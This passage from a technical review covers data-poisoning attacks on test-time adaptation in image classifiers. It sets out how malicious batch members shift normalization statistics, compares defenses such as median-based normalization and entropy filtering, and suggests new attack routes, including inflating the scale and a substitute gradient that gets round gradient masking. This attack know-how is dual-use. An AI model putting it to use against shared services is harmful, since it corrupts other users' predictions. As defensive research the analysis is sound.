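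The blend seems less useful under severe corruption. Park and colleagues reran it at the highest severity with 40 malicious samples. Targeted success on CIFAR-10-C fell from 83.9% to 33.9%, but the error under an indiscriminate attack fell only from 31.0% to 28.0%. For some corruptions the defended network did worse than the undefended one. When contrast was changed, its error under attack was 36.2%, compared with 31.0% for plain TeBN. The blend also raised the average error on a wider 28-layer network, from 37.3% to 43.0%. This is probably because training statistics fit severely corrupted images badly, so the blend adds errors of its own. An operator without labels would have trouble noticing this, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of choosing τ and the number of layers without examples of the new conditions remains unsolved.

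### Moving averages of the statistics

A third source of statistics is the batches that came before. A moving average starts from the training values and updates them a little with every batch:

$$\hat\mu_k = \alpha\,\hat\mu_{k-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_k, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_k = \alpha\,\hat\sigma^2_{k-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_k$$

Here k counts the batches, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma^2_k$ are the current batch's statistics, and $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\sigma^2_0$ come from training. With α = 0.8, the value Park and colleagues used, each new batch contributes 20% of the updated estimate. After ten batches, the training statistics contribute 11%, and the rest comes from recent batches.

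The moving average suits an instant attack, in which all the earlier batches were benign. The attacked batch gets little weight, and most of the weight goes to statistics from benign batches, which fit the current corruption better than the training data do. On CIFAR-10-C, the moving average lowered the success rate of targeted attacks to 18.2%, compared with 33.9% for the blend, although its developers designed it to stabilize adaptation and did not have attackers in mind.

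A cumulative attack should be harder to resist. If the attacker shifts every batch mean by the same amount, the moving average absorbs 20% of the shift after one batch and 89% after ten. Measurements on CIFAR-10-C partly support this. Under an indiscriminate attack, the error was 21.7% when only one batch was malicious and 24.1% when all of them were. (The 24.1% is the mean of the results Park and colleagues list for the 15 corruptions, which don't match their printed average of 28.8%.) The success rate of targeted attacks did not rise. Each batch in that test had a new target, so the shifts probably pointed in different directions and partly canceled out. An attacker who pursued the same goal in every batch might do better.

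Moving averages can also carry an attacker's influence over to later images. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes MixNorm, which predicts statistics for each image separately and refines them with a moving average over earlier images, so it works with any batch size. Such a method can process a victim's image alone and still use statistics that an earlier user has influenced.

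### Starting from an adversarially trained network

The operator can also use a different network for adaptation. Wu and colleagues reasoned that the altered images used in adversarial training also shift the normalization statistics, so a network trained on them should tolerate such shifts. They took two adversarially trained 50-layer networks from a public collection and attacked them under TeBN.

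With 8 malicious samples in a batch of 200, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C was about 80 percentage points lower than on an ordinary network. With 20, it was 52.8% on one protected network and 44.2% on the other, compared with 100% on the ordinary one. With 32, or 16% of the batch, the success rate rose above 70%, and with 40 it reached 92.5% and 77.6%, respectively.

Blending works better on these networks than on ordinary ones. With τ = 0.6, the attack's success rate fell to about 20% with 20 malicious samples. With 40, blending and the layer-wise choice together lowered it by about 70 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also tried DENT, the entropy-minimizing defense that had proved weak against altered images. It lowered the success rate to 35–37% with 20 malicious samples, but with 40 the attack still succeeded 67–72% of the time.

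Whether an adversarially trained network is worth using depends on the benchmark. On ImageNet-C, the two adversarially trained networks reached 53.5% and 53.1% accuracy with TeBN, slightly more than the ordinary network's 52.2%. They reached only about 31% with frozen statistics, so they depended heavily on adapting. On CIFAR-100-C, two other adversarially trained networks reached 57.1% and 54.3% with TeBN, while an ordinary network reached 68.8% with TeBN and 56.4% with frozen statistics. An operator there could get about the same accuracy as the adversarially trained networks by using an ordinary network without adapting it, which would entirely remove the attack through the statistics.

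### Replacing the mean with a median

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reviews several methods designed to stabilize adaptation. Most of them deal with noisy or correlated inputs, while MedBN specifically targets malicious ones. For each channel, MedBN uses

$$\eta_c = \operatorname{med}_{b,h,w}\{z_{bchw}\}, \qquad \rho_c^2 = \operatorname{mean}_{b,h,w}\{(z_{bchw}-\eta_c)^2\}$$

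in place of the batch mean and variance. The median $\eta_c$ is the middle value when all of the channel's values, from every image and every position, stand in order of size. The scale $\rho_c$ comes from the average squared distance to that median. Nothing else in the network changes, and the method needs no retraining.

Statisticians compare estimates of this kind by their breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is 1/n for a mean of n values and one half for a median. Every image contributes the same number of values to a channel, so an attacker who supplies 20% of the images controls 20% of the values, well below the median's breakdown point.

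Park and colleagues prove that the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as m < n/2. The argument takes three steps:

1. By definition, at least half of all the values are at or above the median, and at least half are at or below it.
2. Suppose the median were larger than every benign value. Then all the values at or above it would be malicious, and at least half of the data would have come from the attacker, which contradicts m < n/2.
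3. The same reasoning rules out a median smaller than every benign value.

The median of the mixed batch therefore lies between the smallest and largest benign values, as does the median of the benign values alone, so the attacker can't move the median further than the distance between those two values.

This limit is finite but can be large. An attacker can shift the median well before controlling half of the batch, and the possible shift grows with the share of malicious values, ε. The shift is largest when all the malicious values lie on one side of the benign ones. If they all lie above, the median moves to the point that has a fraction 0.5/(1−ε) of the benign values below it. With ε = 0.2, this is the 62.5th percentile, which for normally distributed values lies 0.32 standard deviations above the center. With ε = 0.4, it is the 83rd percentile, nearly a full standard deviation above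 the center.

### What the median achieves

Park and colleagues tested MedBN against the Distribution Invading Attack at the highest corruption severity. Each batch of 200 contained 40 malicious samples for the CIFAR sets and 20 for ImageNet-C. With TeBN, replacing the mean with the median lowered the success rate of targeted attacks from 83.9% to 19.2% on CIFAR-10-C, from 91.8% to 2.8% on CIFAR-100-C and from 97.8% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C. Under an indiscriminate attack, the error rate fell from 31.0% to 22.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 81.5% to 69.7% on ImageNet-C.

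These figures make it possible to compare the median with the other sources of statistics under an instant attack:

| Statistics | Targeted success, CIFAR-10-C | Targeted success, ImageNet-C | Indiscriminate error, CIFAR-10-C | Indiscriminate error, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean (TeBN) | 83.9% | 97.8% | 31.0% | 81.5% |
| Blend with training statistics | 33.9% | 32.2% | 28.0% | 77.3% |
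| Moving average | 18.2% | 11.0% | 21.7% | 73.2% |
| Median (MedBN) | 19.2% | 0.4% | 22.3% | 69.7% |
| Median and blend | 8.8% | 1.1% | 19.1% | 69.2% |
| Median and moving average | 8.7% | 0.3% | 17.8% | 70.2% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the median alone is no better than the moving average, but combining the median with either of the other two gave a lower error and a lower attack success rate than any of the three alone. The median's clear advantage is on ImageNet-C, where the attacker controlled 10% of the batch and had to make the model predict one specific label out of 1,000.

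The defense weakens steadily with more malicious samples, as the movement of the median would suggest. The second column below gives the maximum distance, in standard deviations, that malicious samples can move the median of normally distributed values. The other columns come from tests with TeBN on CIFAR-10-C.

| Malicious samples out of 200 | Largest shift of the median | Targeted success, mean | Targeted success, median | Indiscriminate error, mean | Indiscriminate error, median |
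|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 21.6% | 7.1% | 19.1% | 16.4% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 42.0% | 10.3% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| 40 | 0.32 | 84.0% | 19.2% | 31.0% | 22.3% |
| 60 | 0.57 | 96.7% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 28.0% |
| 80 | 0.97 | 99.5% | 38.3% | 50.5% | 34.2% |

On CIFAR-100-C with 80 malicious samples, targeted success under MedBN was only 4.3%, but the indiscriminate attack raised the error from 40.8% to 61.4%. Forcing one particular label out of 100 is much harder than causing some mistake, so a low targeted success rate doesn't show that other users' predictions are safe.

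Targeted success on CIFAR-10-C also depended on batch size. With the malicious share held at about 20%, the success rate stayed close to 20% for batches of 32 to 200 images and rose to 29.1% for batches of 16. Park and colleagues also tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, with one malicious image in each batch of three. The attack changed a chosen pixel's label in 69.2% of attempts when normalization used the mean and in none when it used the median.

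Without an attack, MedBN raised TeBN's error from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C, from 40.1% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. Part of this increase may come from skewed channels, in which the median and the mean differ even when every input is benign. The network was trained with means, so using medians slightly shifts the values it receives.

Park and colleagues also tested MedBN in methods that update the model's weights. In TENT, it cut the targeted attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C from 72.4% to 18.4%. When every batch contained malicious samples, TENT's error under the indiscriminate attack was 31.4% with means and 20.8% with medians, again averaged over the 15 corruptions. The attack in these tests ignored the weight update, so the tests give little evidence of how MedBN would fare against malicious samples designed to exploit it. Nguyen and Nguyen report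 that their trigger attack still works well against existing defenses.

### The scale is still an average

MedBN uses the median for the center of each channel but an average for the scale. To see how much this matters, suppose a channel's benign values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker supplies 20% of the batch and sets all of those values to 10.

The ordinary mean moves to 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, while the median moves only to 0.32. The ordinary variance becomes

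$$0.8\,(1 + 2^2) + 0.2\,(10-2)^2 = 16.8,$$

a standard deviation of about 4.1. MedBN measures the squared distances from the median instead:

$$0.8\,(1 + 0.32^2) + 0.2\,(10-0.32)^2 \approx 19.6,$$

which gives a scale of about 4.4. MedBN's scale is therefore slightly worse than the ordinary one. This is always so, because for any set of values

$$\rho_c^2 = \sigma_c^2 + (\mu_c - \eta_c)^2 .$$

The further the attacker moves the mean from the median, the more MedBN's scale exceeds the ordinary standard deviation. This scale has a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as the mean.

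The table shows what happens to a benign value of 1, which would stay at 1 without the attack. It includes a blend with τ = 0.6, under the favorable assumption that the training statistics match the benign values exactly.

| Method | Center | Scale | A benign 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Batch mean and variance | 2.00 | 4.10 | −0.24 |
| Blend, τ = 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.71 | 0.07 |
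| MedBN | 0.32 | 4.43 | 0.15 |

The median keeps most of the signs right. Under the ordinary formula, only 2% of benign values remain above zero after normalization, so if the next operation replaces negative numbers with zero, the channel outputs zero for almost all of them. Under MedBN, 37.5% remain above zero, compared with 50% without the attack. But MedBN shrinks the differences between images. Two benign values that should be 1 apart end up 0.23 apart, so the channel has much less influence on later layers. If the attacker can push the malicious values further out, the scale grows almost in proportion and the benign values end up even closer together, near zero.

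The example also suggests why combining methods helps. Blending limits the scale because it mixes in a training variance that the attacker can't change, and the median limits how far the center moves. With the same τ of 0.6, the two together would give a center of 0.13 and a scale of 2.9.

### A median for the scale as well

The obvious repair is to make the scale a median too. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the middle value of the distances from the median:

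$$\mathrm{MAD}_c = \operatorname{med}_{b,h,w}\,|z_{bchw}-\eta_c|$$

Its breakdown point is one half. In the worked example, it rises by 38% under attack, from 0.67 to 0.93, while MedBN's scale more than quadruples. Whether the malicious values are 10 or 10,000 hardly matters, because only their position in the order counts.

Park and colleagues tested this version with the same numbers of malicious samples as before:

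| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error without attack, mean | 14.9% | 40.1% | 66.6% |
| Error without attack, MedBN | 15.2% | 40.8% | 69.6% |
| Error without attack, MAD | 18.4% | 46.1% | 85.1% |
| Targeted success, MedBN | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Targeted success, MAD | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Indiscriminate error, MedBN | 22.3% | 48.6% | 69.7% |
| Indiscriminate error, MAD | 23.5% | 53.4% | 85.0% |

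With MAD, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C almost stopped working. But MAD reduced accuracy so much that on every benchmark the network made more mistakes under an indiscriminate attack than it did with MedBN. On ImageNet-C, MedBN had already reduced targeted success to almost nothing, so MAD had little left to improve, and its 85.1% error without an attack was higher than undefended TeBN's 81.5% error under one. Park and colleagues therefore kept the average in MedBN's scale.

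Some of that accuracy loss may be avoidable. For normally distributed data, the MAD is 0.674 standard deviations, so statisticians usually multiply it by 1.4826 to make the two comparable. The paper's formula omits this factor. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the normalized values were roughly 1.5 times as large as those the network was trained on, even without an attack, and the error would have compounded from layer to layer. Rescaling would not weaken the defense, since a constant factor leaves the breakdown point unchanged. In the worked example, the rescaled MAD rises from 1 to 1.38, and a benign value of 1 becomes 0.49, compared with 0.15 under MedBN. It is unclear how much accuracy the factor would recover on real networks, because their channels need not follow a normal distribution and Park and colleagues report no comparison with a rescaled MAD.

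### Many channels and many layers

The proof for the median limits the shift in each channel separately, but a layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, and small shifts can add up. Suppose the next layer sums 64 channels with weights of equal size, and the benign values vary independently across channels. An attacker with 20% of the batch shifts each median by 0.32 standard deviations, in whichever direction pushes the sum the same way. The sum then moves by 0.32 × √64, or about 2.6 of its own standard deviations. With 512 channels, it would move by about 7. A real attacker has less freedom, because all of an image's channels are computed from the same pixels, but the limit on each channel doesn't rule out a large combined effect.

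Park and colleagues extend their theorem to several channels at once. Taking the median of each channel separately, as MedBN does, keeps the combined shift finite while malicious samples are a minority, but the limit grows with the number of channels. They also consider the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples. For this they limit the shift to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{m}{n-m}\right)^2}}\;\max_{x_j\ \text{benign}}\;\big\|x_j-\operatorname{med}(\text{benign})\big\| .$$

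With 20% malicious samples, the first factor is only 1.03. The second factor, the distance from the benign median to the farthest benign sample, tends to grow with the number of channels. Computing a geometric median also requires a separate optimization at every layer, which Park and colleagues consider too much computation for networks with so many features.

The theorem may also protect deeper layers less, because it limits the median of the whole batch to the range of the benign values entering the same layer. The attacker can't influence those values in the first normalization layer. From the second layer on, they have already passed through statistics that the attacker shifted, so their range may have moved too. The theorem doesn't limit how much the layers in between can magnify a shift. If each of 53 layers enlarged it by 5%, it would be about 13 times as large at the end.

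In the networks Park and colleagues examined, the median reduced this build-up. With ordinary statistics, the malicious samples' features were close to the benign ones in the early layers but moved away from them in the deeper ones. With medians, they stayed among the benign features in every layer, and in the deeper layers the attack shifted both the center and the scale less than it did with means. These results cover one way of crafting the samples. Proving that a benign image keeps its label would require tracking the largest possible shift through every layer, including its effect on the scale, and showing that it stays smaller than the margin between the two most probable classes.

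## How robust statistics fare when the attacker plans for them

The proof for MedBN does not rule out every attack, and only experiments can show how much harm an informed attacker can still do. Park and colleagues, who proposed MedBN, ran the first of these experiments. Two later groups reported bypassing the defense by crafting malicious samples on a network with ordinary batch normalization and sending them to one that uses medians.

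### The developers' own tests

The main attack on MedBN, which had a 19.2% targeted success rate on CIFAR-10-C, already assumed an attacker who knew the victim's formula. Park and colleagues used the Distribution Invading Attack, but when the victim used medians, they also used medians to recompute the statistics. The attacker took 100 steps of 1/255 each and could use any valid pixel values.

A separate test, which they call adaptive, adds a penalty to the attacker's loss:

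$$\big|\operatorname{med}(B_{mal}) - \operatorname{med}(B_{ben})\big|$$

The penalty keeps the median of the malicious samples close to that of the benign ones. These are the targeted success rates against TENT on CIFAR-10-C:

| What the attacker used | Batch mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 72.4% | 18.4% |
| Starting weights only | 53.7% | 11.2% |
| Current weights and the penalty | 31.9% | 7.5% |

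The penalty itself seems to explain why the adaptive attack did poorly, so the results are weak evidence for Park and colleagues' conclusion that MedBN withstands adaptive attacks. The penalty cut the success rate by 56% when TENT used means and by 59% when it used medians, so its effect was about the same with and without the defense. The attack works by shifting the statistics, which the penalty discourages. Such a penalty might help against a filter that rejects unusual-looking samples, but MedBN doesn't reject anything, so an attacker who knew the defense would leave the penalty out. The plain attack's 18.4% success rate is therefore more informative, and a better attack could raise it.

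Another of their tests limited each pixel change to 8/255. Under TeBN, this lowered the attack's success rate from 83.9% to 58.0% with means, but only from 19.2% to 16.1% with medians. The small drop with medians may reflect the protection that the theorem guarantees, because a very extreme value moves a median no further than a moderately extreme one. Alternatively, the attacker's search may have failed to find unrestricted samples that would have worked.

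### Why medians hamper a gradient search

The second explanation is plausible because of how a median responds to small changes. A channel contains N = nHW values, counting every image and position. The mean passes a gradient of 1/N to each of them. For the median,

$$\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i \text{ is the middle value} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

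In a batch of 200 images with 32 by 32 feature maps, each channel has 204,800 values, and the median passes its whole gradient to the middle one. (When the number of values is even, as it is here, the two middle values share the gradient or the software picks one of them.) If malicious samples supply a fifth of the values and have the same distribution as the benign ones, the middle value belongs to a benign image in about four channels out of five. In those channels, the median passes no gradient directly to the attacker's images.

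The scale behaves differently because MedBN still computes it as an average. For every value except the middle one,

$$\frac{\partial \rho^2}{\partial z_i} = \frac{2}{N}(z_i-\eta).$$

The effect on a target image's normalized value, with t again standing for its value before normalization, is therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\left[\frac{t-\eta}{\rho}\right] = -\frac{(t-\eta)(z_i-\eta)}{N\rho^3}.$$

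With ordinary batch normalization, the same derivative has a second term, −1/(Nσ), which describes how malicious samples shift the center. Using medians removes that term. The remaining term can stretch or shrink the target's distance from the center but can't move the target to the other side. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to change the scale, but it is almost no help in moving the center, even though the center can still move by up to 0.32 standard deviations when 20% of the batch is malicious.

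This is a form of gradient masking, and the usual remedy should work. The attacker would compute true medians in the forward pass and use the mean's derivative in the backward pass. This substitution is reasonable because raising many values raises both the mean and the median. Neither Park and colleagues nor the two later groups report such an attack. The later groups used ordinary batch normalization in both passes. Athalye and colleagues found that using a substitute in both passes made attacks on other defenses much weaker, so the later groups' attacks are probably not the strongest possible.

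### The Feature Collapse Attack

Rifat and colleagues designed the first of these later attacks, an indiscriminate one, to work without true labels. The attacker knows which adaptation method the victim uses.

They start from a formula for the error that an attacker can cause:

$$R = P(\text{wrong}) + P(\text{changeable}) \times P(\text{right}).$$

The first term is the error on unaltered images. The second is the chance that a small alteration can change the prediction, multiplied by the chance that the prediction was right. Measuring the first term requires labels, so Rifat and colleagues replace it with something the attacker can compute without them. They rely on neural collapse, a pattern other researchers observed in networks trained for a long time, in which the features in the last layer before the output cluster tightly around one average per class. These averages are equally far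 from the overall average, and the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest one.

Write $h_i$ for the last-layer features of benign image i, and $h_i'$ for its features after the model has adapted to the attacked batch. Let $\mu_{\hat c_i}$ be the average feature vector of the images that the model puts in the same class as image i, $\mu_G$ the average over the batch, and $p_i$ the probability the model gives its predicted class. The attacker maximizes

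$$L = \sum_{i\ \text{benign}} \Big[\, d(h_i,\mu_{\hat c_i}) \;-\; d(h_i,\mu_G) \;+\; p_i\, d(h_i,h_i') \,\Big],$$

where d is a distance based on the angle between two feature vectors.

The first term pushes each image away from the average of its predicted class, which makes a different prediction more likely. But the attacker can estimate these averages only roughly, because some predicted labels are wrong and a batch of 200 from CIFAR-100-C holds only about two images per class. The second term therefore pulls all the images toward the overall average, where the classes are hardest to tell apart. The third term rewards any large change that the adaptation causes in an image's features, which breaks up the tight clusters. Its weight $p_i$ is a proxy for the unknown probability that the original prediction was right.

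The attacker searches with projected gradient descent and, at each step, runs the victim's adaptation method on the mixed batch, including any weight update. The faster version of the Distribution Invading Attack ignores that update.

In the main tests, 40 of the 200 images in a batch were malicious. The attacker took 100 steps of 2/255 and could change each pixel by at most 8/255. Rifat and colleagues used a 32-layer network for the CIFAR sets and averaged over all five levels of severity. For ImageNet-C they used a 50-layer network and severity level 3. These are the error rates on benign images under TeBN:

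| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.0% | 51.4% | 43.8% |
| Older attack, predicted labels | 21.0% | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Older attack, true labels | 34.1% | 64.2% | 51.5% |
| Feature Collapse Attack, no labels | 38.9% | 64.0% | 51.1% |

On two benchmarks, the new attack did almost as much harm as the older one with true labels, and on CIFAR-10-C it did more. One likely reason is that the older attack raises the total loss, which it can do without adding an error by making an already misclassified image more wrong. An attacker who has the labels can ignore them and use the new attack, so the older attack's 34.1% was not the most that a well-informed attacker could achieve.

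The third term had the largest effect. Alone, it raised the error on CIFAR-10-C to 34.3%, compared with 21.2% for the first term alone and 23.2% for the second. The first and third together raised it to 37.9%. Error also increased with the number of malicious samples, as it should in a sound test, from 25.1% with 10 to 49.8% with 80.

On ImageNet-C, the attack's effect depended heavily on the network. It raised the error of the 50-layer network by about 7 points and that of MobileNet-v2, a small network meant for phones, by about 17 points, from 54.2% to 71.4%.

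Rifat and colleagues found that TENT's error dropped by two points when the attacker had only the starting weights, but hiding the current weights may protect average accuracy even less than this suggests. In the same comparison, TeBN's error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 38.9% to 36.0%, even though TeBN never changes the weights and the attacker therefore had the current ones in both tests. Some other difference between the tests must account for TeBN's drop, and it may account for part of TENT's as well.

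### The same attack against three defenses

Rifat and colleagues first tested the attack on normalization statistics that blend training and test values. As the weight τ on the training statistics rose, TeBN's error on CIFAR-10-C under attack fell slowly:

| Weight on training statistics | TeBN | TENT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 38.0% |
| 0.4 | 37.7% | 35.3% |
| 0.6 | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| 0.8 | 34.2% | 33.6% |

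Even at τ = 0.8, the blend removed only about a quarter of the increase in error that the attack caused under TeBN. At τ = 0.6, it removed about 14%. Park and colleagues found a similar result with the older attack, where a blend of 0.6 removed just under a fifth of the increase. The two groups used different attacks and networks, and both found that blending does little against an indiscriminate attack. Rifat and colleagues don't list the error at each value of τ without an attack, so part of the remaining error may come from the blend itself.

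Adversarial training gave much better protection. On a 28-layer network trained to resist pixel changes of up to 8/255, the attack raised TeBN's error only from 19.2% to 21.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 42.0% to 43.0% on CIFAR-100-C. When the attack was limited by the total size of the change to an image, which the network had not been trained for, the errors were 23.5% and 46.4%. Without an attack, an ordinary network of the same kind had errors of 17.1% and 31.3%, so adversarial training raised the error without an attack by about 2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 on CIFAR-100-C. Training on randomly mixed and distorted images, which helps with distribution shift, gave less protection, and the attack raised that network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 15.4% to 24.3%.

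In the MedBN test, the attacker crafted malicious samples using ordinary batch normalization and sent them to a victim model that used medians. Rifat and colleagues conclude that MedBN is largely ineffective and only makes malicious samples harder to generate. Their evidence is a bar chart for five adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C without numerical values, so it is unclear how much protection remains. They also don't report results for a Feature Collapse Attack that uses medians while crafting samples, which would show whether crafting them with ordinary batch normalization works better.

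### Where the two accounts of MedBN conflict

Park and colleagues got their best results against targeted attacks, which Rifat and colleagues did not test on MedBN. Park and colleagues had already found the median less effective against indiscriminate attacks.

The theorem is also consistent with the chart. It holds however the attacker finds the samples, so the median does more than make the search harder. But the theorem doesn't rule out serious harm.

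Differences in setup make the numbers hard to compare. Park and colleagues used a 26-layer network, the highest corruption severity and, in most tests, unlimited pixel changes. Rifat and colleagues used a 32-layer network, all severities and a pixel-change limit of 8/255. The tighter limit should have made their attack weaker, so it can't explain why they found MedBN less effective. The attack's objective might explain it, since the Feature Collapse Attack did more harm than the older attack even on undefended models.

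The two papers disagree about how much MedBN reduces indiscriminate harm when a fifth of the batch is malicious. Under Park and colleagues' attack, the median cut the increase in error from 16 points to 7, but Rifat and colleagues found little benefit. If Rifat and colleagues are right, samples crafted on ordinary batch normalization harm MedBN more than samples crafted with the correct formula, and Park and colleagues' figures for both kinds of attack may be too favorable. Running the older attack on MedBN with samples crafted each way, on the same network and batches, would settle the disagreement.

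### Targeted attacks that use a trigger

Nguyen and Nguyen supplied a targeted test with their 2026 trigger attack, which they also crafted on ordinary batch normalization. The attacker can't see the batch that the victim's image will be in, so the attack rehearses on many imaginary batches made from the attacker's own images. It repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Divide the attacker's images at random into three groups. Between 5 and 20% stand in for victims and receive the trigger, 40 to 60% carry the alterations that the attacker is optimizing, and the rest stand in for bystanders.
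2. Run the mixed batch through the starting network with ordinary batch normalization, and measure how far the stand-in victims are from receiving the chosen label.
3. Measure how much the bystanders' predicted probabilities differ from those in the same batch without the trigger and the alterations.
4. Change the alterations to reduce both quantities, and clip them to 16/255 per pixel.

The two aims pulled in opposing directions in 99.9% of the steps. Simply adding the two losses gave a success rate of only 37.7% on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five adaptation methods with the wave-pattern trigger. Ignoring the bystanders gave 87.4%, but the chosen label then appeared suspiciously often. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore give priority to the attack. With a for the gradient of the attack loss and c for that of the bystander loss, they choose the direction d that solves

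$$\max_{d}\;\min_{0\le w\le 1}\;\big(w\,a+(1-w)\,c\big)^{\!\top} d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-a\|_M \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|a\| .$$

The constraint keeps d close to the attack gradient, a. The distance M penalizes movement from a toward the other gradient, c, more heavily the more the two disagree. This raised the attack's success rate to 91.0% and kept the mix of predicted labels close to normal.

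The attacker's goal also made a large difference. Under TENT, the Feature Collapse Attack in its original form put the chosen label on only 6.7% of images with the wave pattern. That rose to 54.8% after Nguyen and Nguyen built the attack's loss into their rehearsal procedure.

They then tested their attack against several defenses on CIFAR-10-C. EATA, in this table, updates only on confident samples, and CoTTA averages the weights over time:

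| Defense | Success, wave pattern | Success, patch |
|---|---|---|
| None (TENT) | 89.6% | 79.3% |
| TENT with MedBN | 78.0% | 71.9% |
| TENT with trigger removal | not reported | 51.5% |
| EATA | 90.2% | 80.3% |
| CoTTA | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| CoTTA, attacker also blurs, crops and flips the samples | 41.4% | 41.6% |

Across the five adaptation methods, MedBN lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 16 points, leaving it at 76.9 to 84.4% for the wave pattern and 71.9 to 83.1% for the patch. Trigger removal, an older defense that tries to clean images before the model classifies them, lowered the success rate for the patch by 27 to 30 points.

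Nguyen and Nguyen attribute MedBN's earlier success mainly to gradient masking and argue that shifts crafted against means also work against medians. But in this test the attacker supplied half of the batch, and MedBN's guarantee holds only when malicious samples are a minority. The test shows that MedBN gives little protection to a service on which one attacker sends as many images as everyone else combined. It doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' results, which they obtained with a malicious share of 20%.

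The attack still works with smaller malicious shares when the victim uses means. Its average success rate was about 60% when the share varied evenly between 10 and 50% from batch to batch, and about 38% when most batches were close to 10% malicious. Nguyen and Nguyen report no test of MedBN with these smaller shares. The median should help more at these shares, since an attacker can shift it by any amount when half the batch is malicious but by at most 0.14 standard deviations when 10% is.

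### MedBN when most inputs are malicious

Another 2026 test goes well beyond the guarantee. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* compares TENT with and without MedBN on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The attacker alters images on a separately trained network, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and they replace some or all of the originals. Averaged over the four kinds of picture, accuracy was:

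| Share of altered images | Frozen network | TENT | TENT with MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.1% | 85.3% | 83.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| 100% | 37.6% | 27.8% | 25.0% |

MedBN gave no benefit, and both adapting models did worse than the frozen one once the attacker altered half of the images. But these figures include the altered images, which the attacker crafted to be misclassified and which MedBN was not meant to correct. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well medians protect other people's inputs.

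The paper's own defense, SAFER, combines predictions from several randomly altered copies of each image. On the paintings, it kept accuracy above 70% when every image was malicious but the attacker did not know about the defense. Accuracy fell to between 6 and 7% when the attacker knew about it and averaged gradients over eight random draws of the copies.

### An attack on the scale

None of these tests aims at the part of MedBN that has no guarantee. An attacker could leave the center alone and inflate the scale instead. Suppose again that a channel's benign values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a fifth of the batch is malicious. This time the attacker sets half of the malicious values to 10 and half to −10. By symmetry, the mean and the median both stay at 0. The squared scale is the same under both formulas:

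$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 100 = 20.8,$$

which gives a scale of about 4.6. A benign value of 1 becomes 0.22 whether the network uses means or medians, so against this attack MedBN has no advantage at all. Blending with accurate training statistics at τ = 0.6 would give 0.33, and a rescaled median absolute deviation would give about 0.76.

An attacker would not need a substitute gradient to maximize the scale, because the scale has a smooth gradient with respect to every malicious value. Maximizing it in the layers where the attack does the most harm would blur the differences between all benign images. Maximizing it only in channels that carry evidence for the target's true class might allow a targeted attack. It is unknown whether either approach works on a real network, because an image's pixels determine all of its channels at once, so the attacker can't set the channels independently.

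Park and colleagues' attack did not account for the weight update, so that needs its own test too. The attack by Su and colleagues, which raised TENT's error to 73.9% by provoking large updates, would be a more demanding test for TENT with MedBN. Tests of any of these attacks should vary the share of malicious inputs from about 5% to just under half and include the same network frozen for comparison. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, a new attack would have to nearly double MedBN's 22.3% error before adapting became worse than keeping the network frozen.

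## Filtering inputs by entropy and confidence

Medians and blended statistics leave TENT's gradient step open to malicious samples. A filter reduces this exposure by letting the model learn only from inputs that pass a test, though the model still predicts a label for every input. Three common adaptation methods, EATA, SAR and SoTTA, have such a filter. They were designed mainly to cope with messy data, so how well their filters work against an attacker is a separate question.

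### Why adaptation methods skip uncertain inputs

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sorted ImageNet-C images by the entropy of the model's predictions, adapted the model on different portions of the list and measured its accuracy on all the images. The low-entropy images helped most, and including the most uncertain ones lowered accuracy, probably because uncertain predictions give unreliable gradients. If a model assigns 30% to one class and 28% to another, lowering the entropy mostly pushes it toward the first class, which is hardly more likely to be right.

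Uncertain inputs can also make a model collapse into confidently giving every image the same label, which keeps the entropy low. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) watched a 50-layer network collapse on heavily corrupted images. Its gradients jumped in size as the collapse began and then fell almost to zero, which suggested that a few samples with large gradients had caused the collapse.

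The direct remedy would be to reject or shrink large gradients, but their typical size varies with the network and the corruption. When Niu and colleagues capped the gradients, a tight cap left the model little better than a frozen one and a loose cap didn't prevent the collapse. Entropy is easier to threshold because it always lies between 0 and ln C for C classes. High-entropy samples often have large gradients, so filtering them out removes many of the large gradients.

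### EATA's threshold and redundancy check

EATA, the method Niu and colleagues proposed in 2022, multiplies each sample's entropy loss by a weight:

$$S(x) = e^{\,E_0 - E(x)} \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[E(x) < E_0\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\cos(f(x), m) < \epsilon\big]$$

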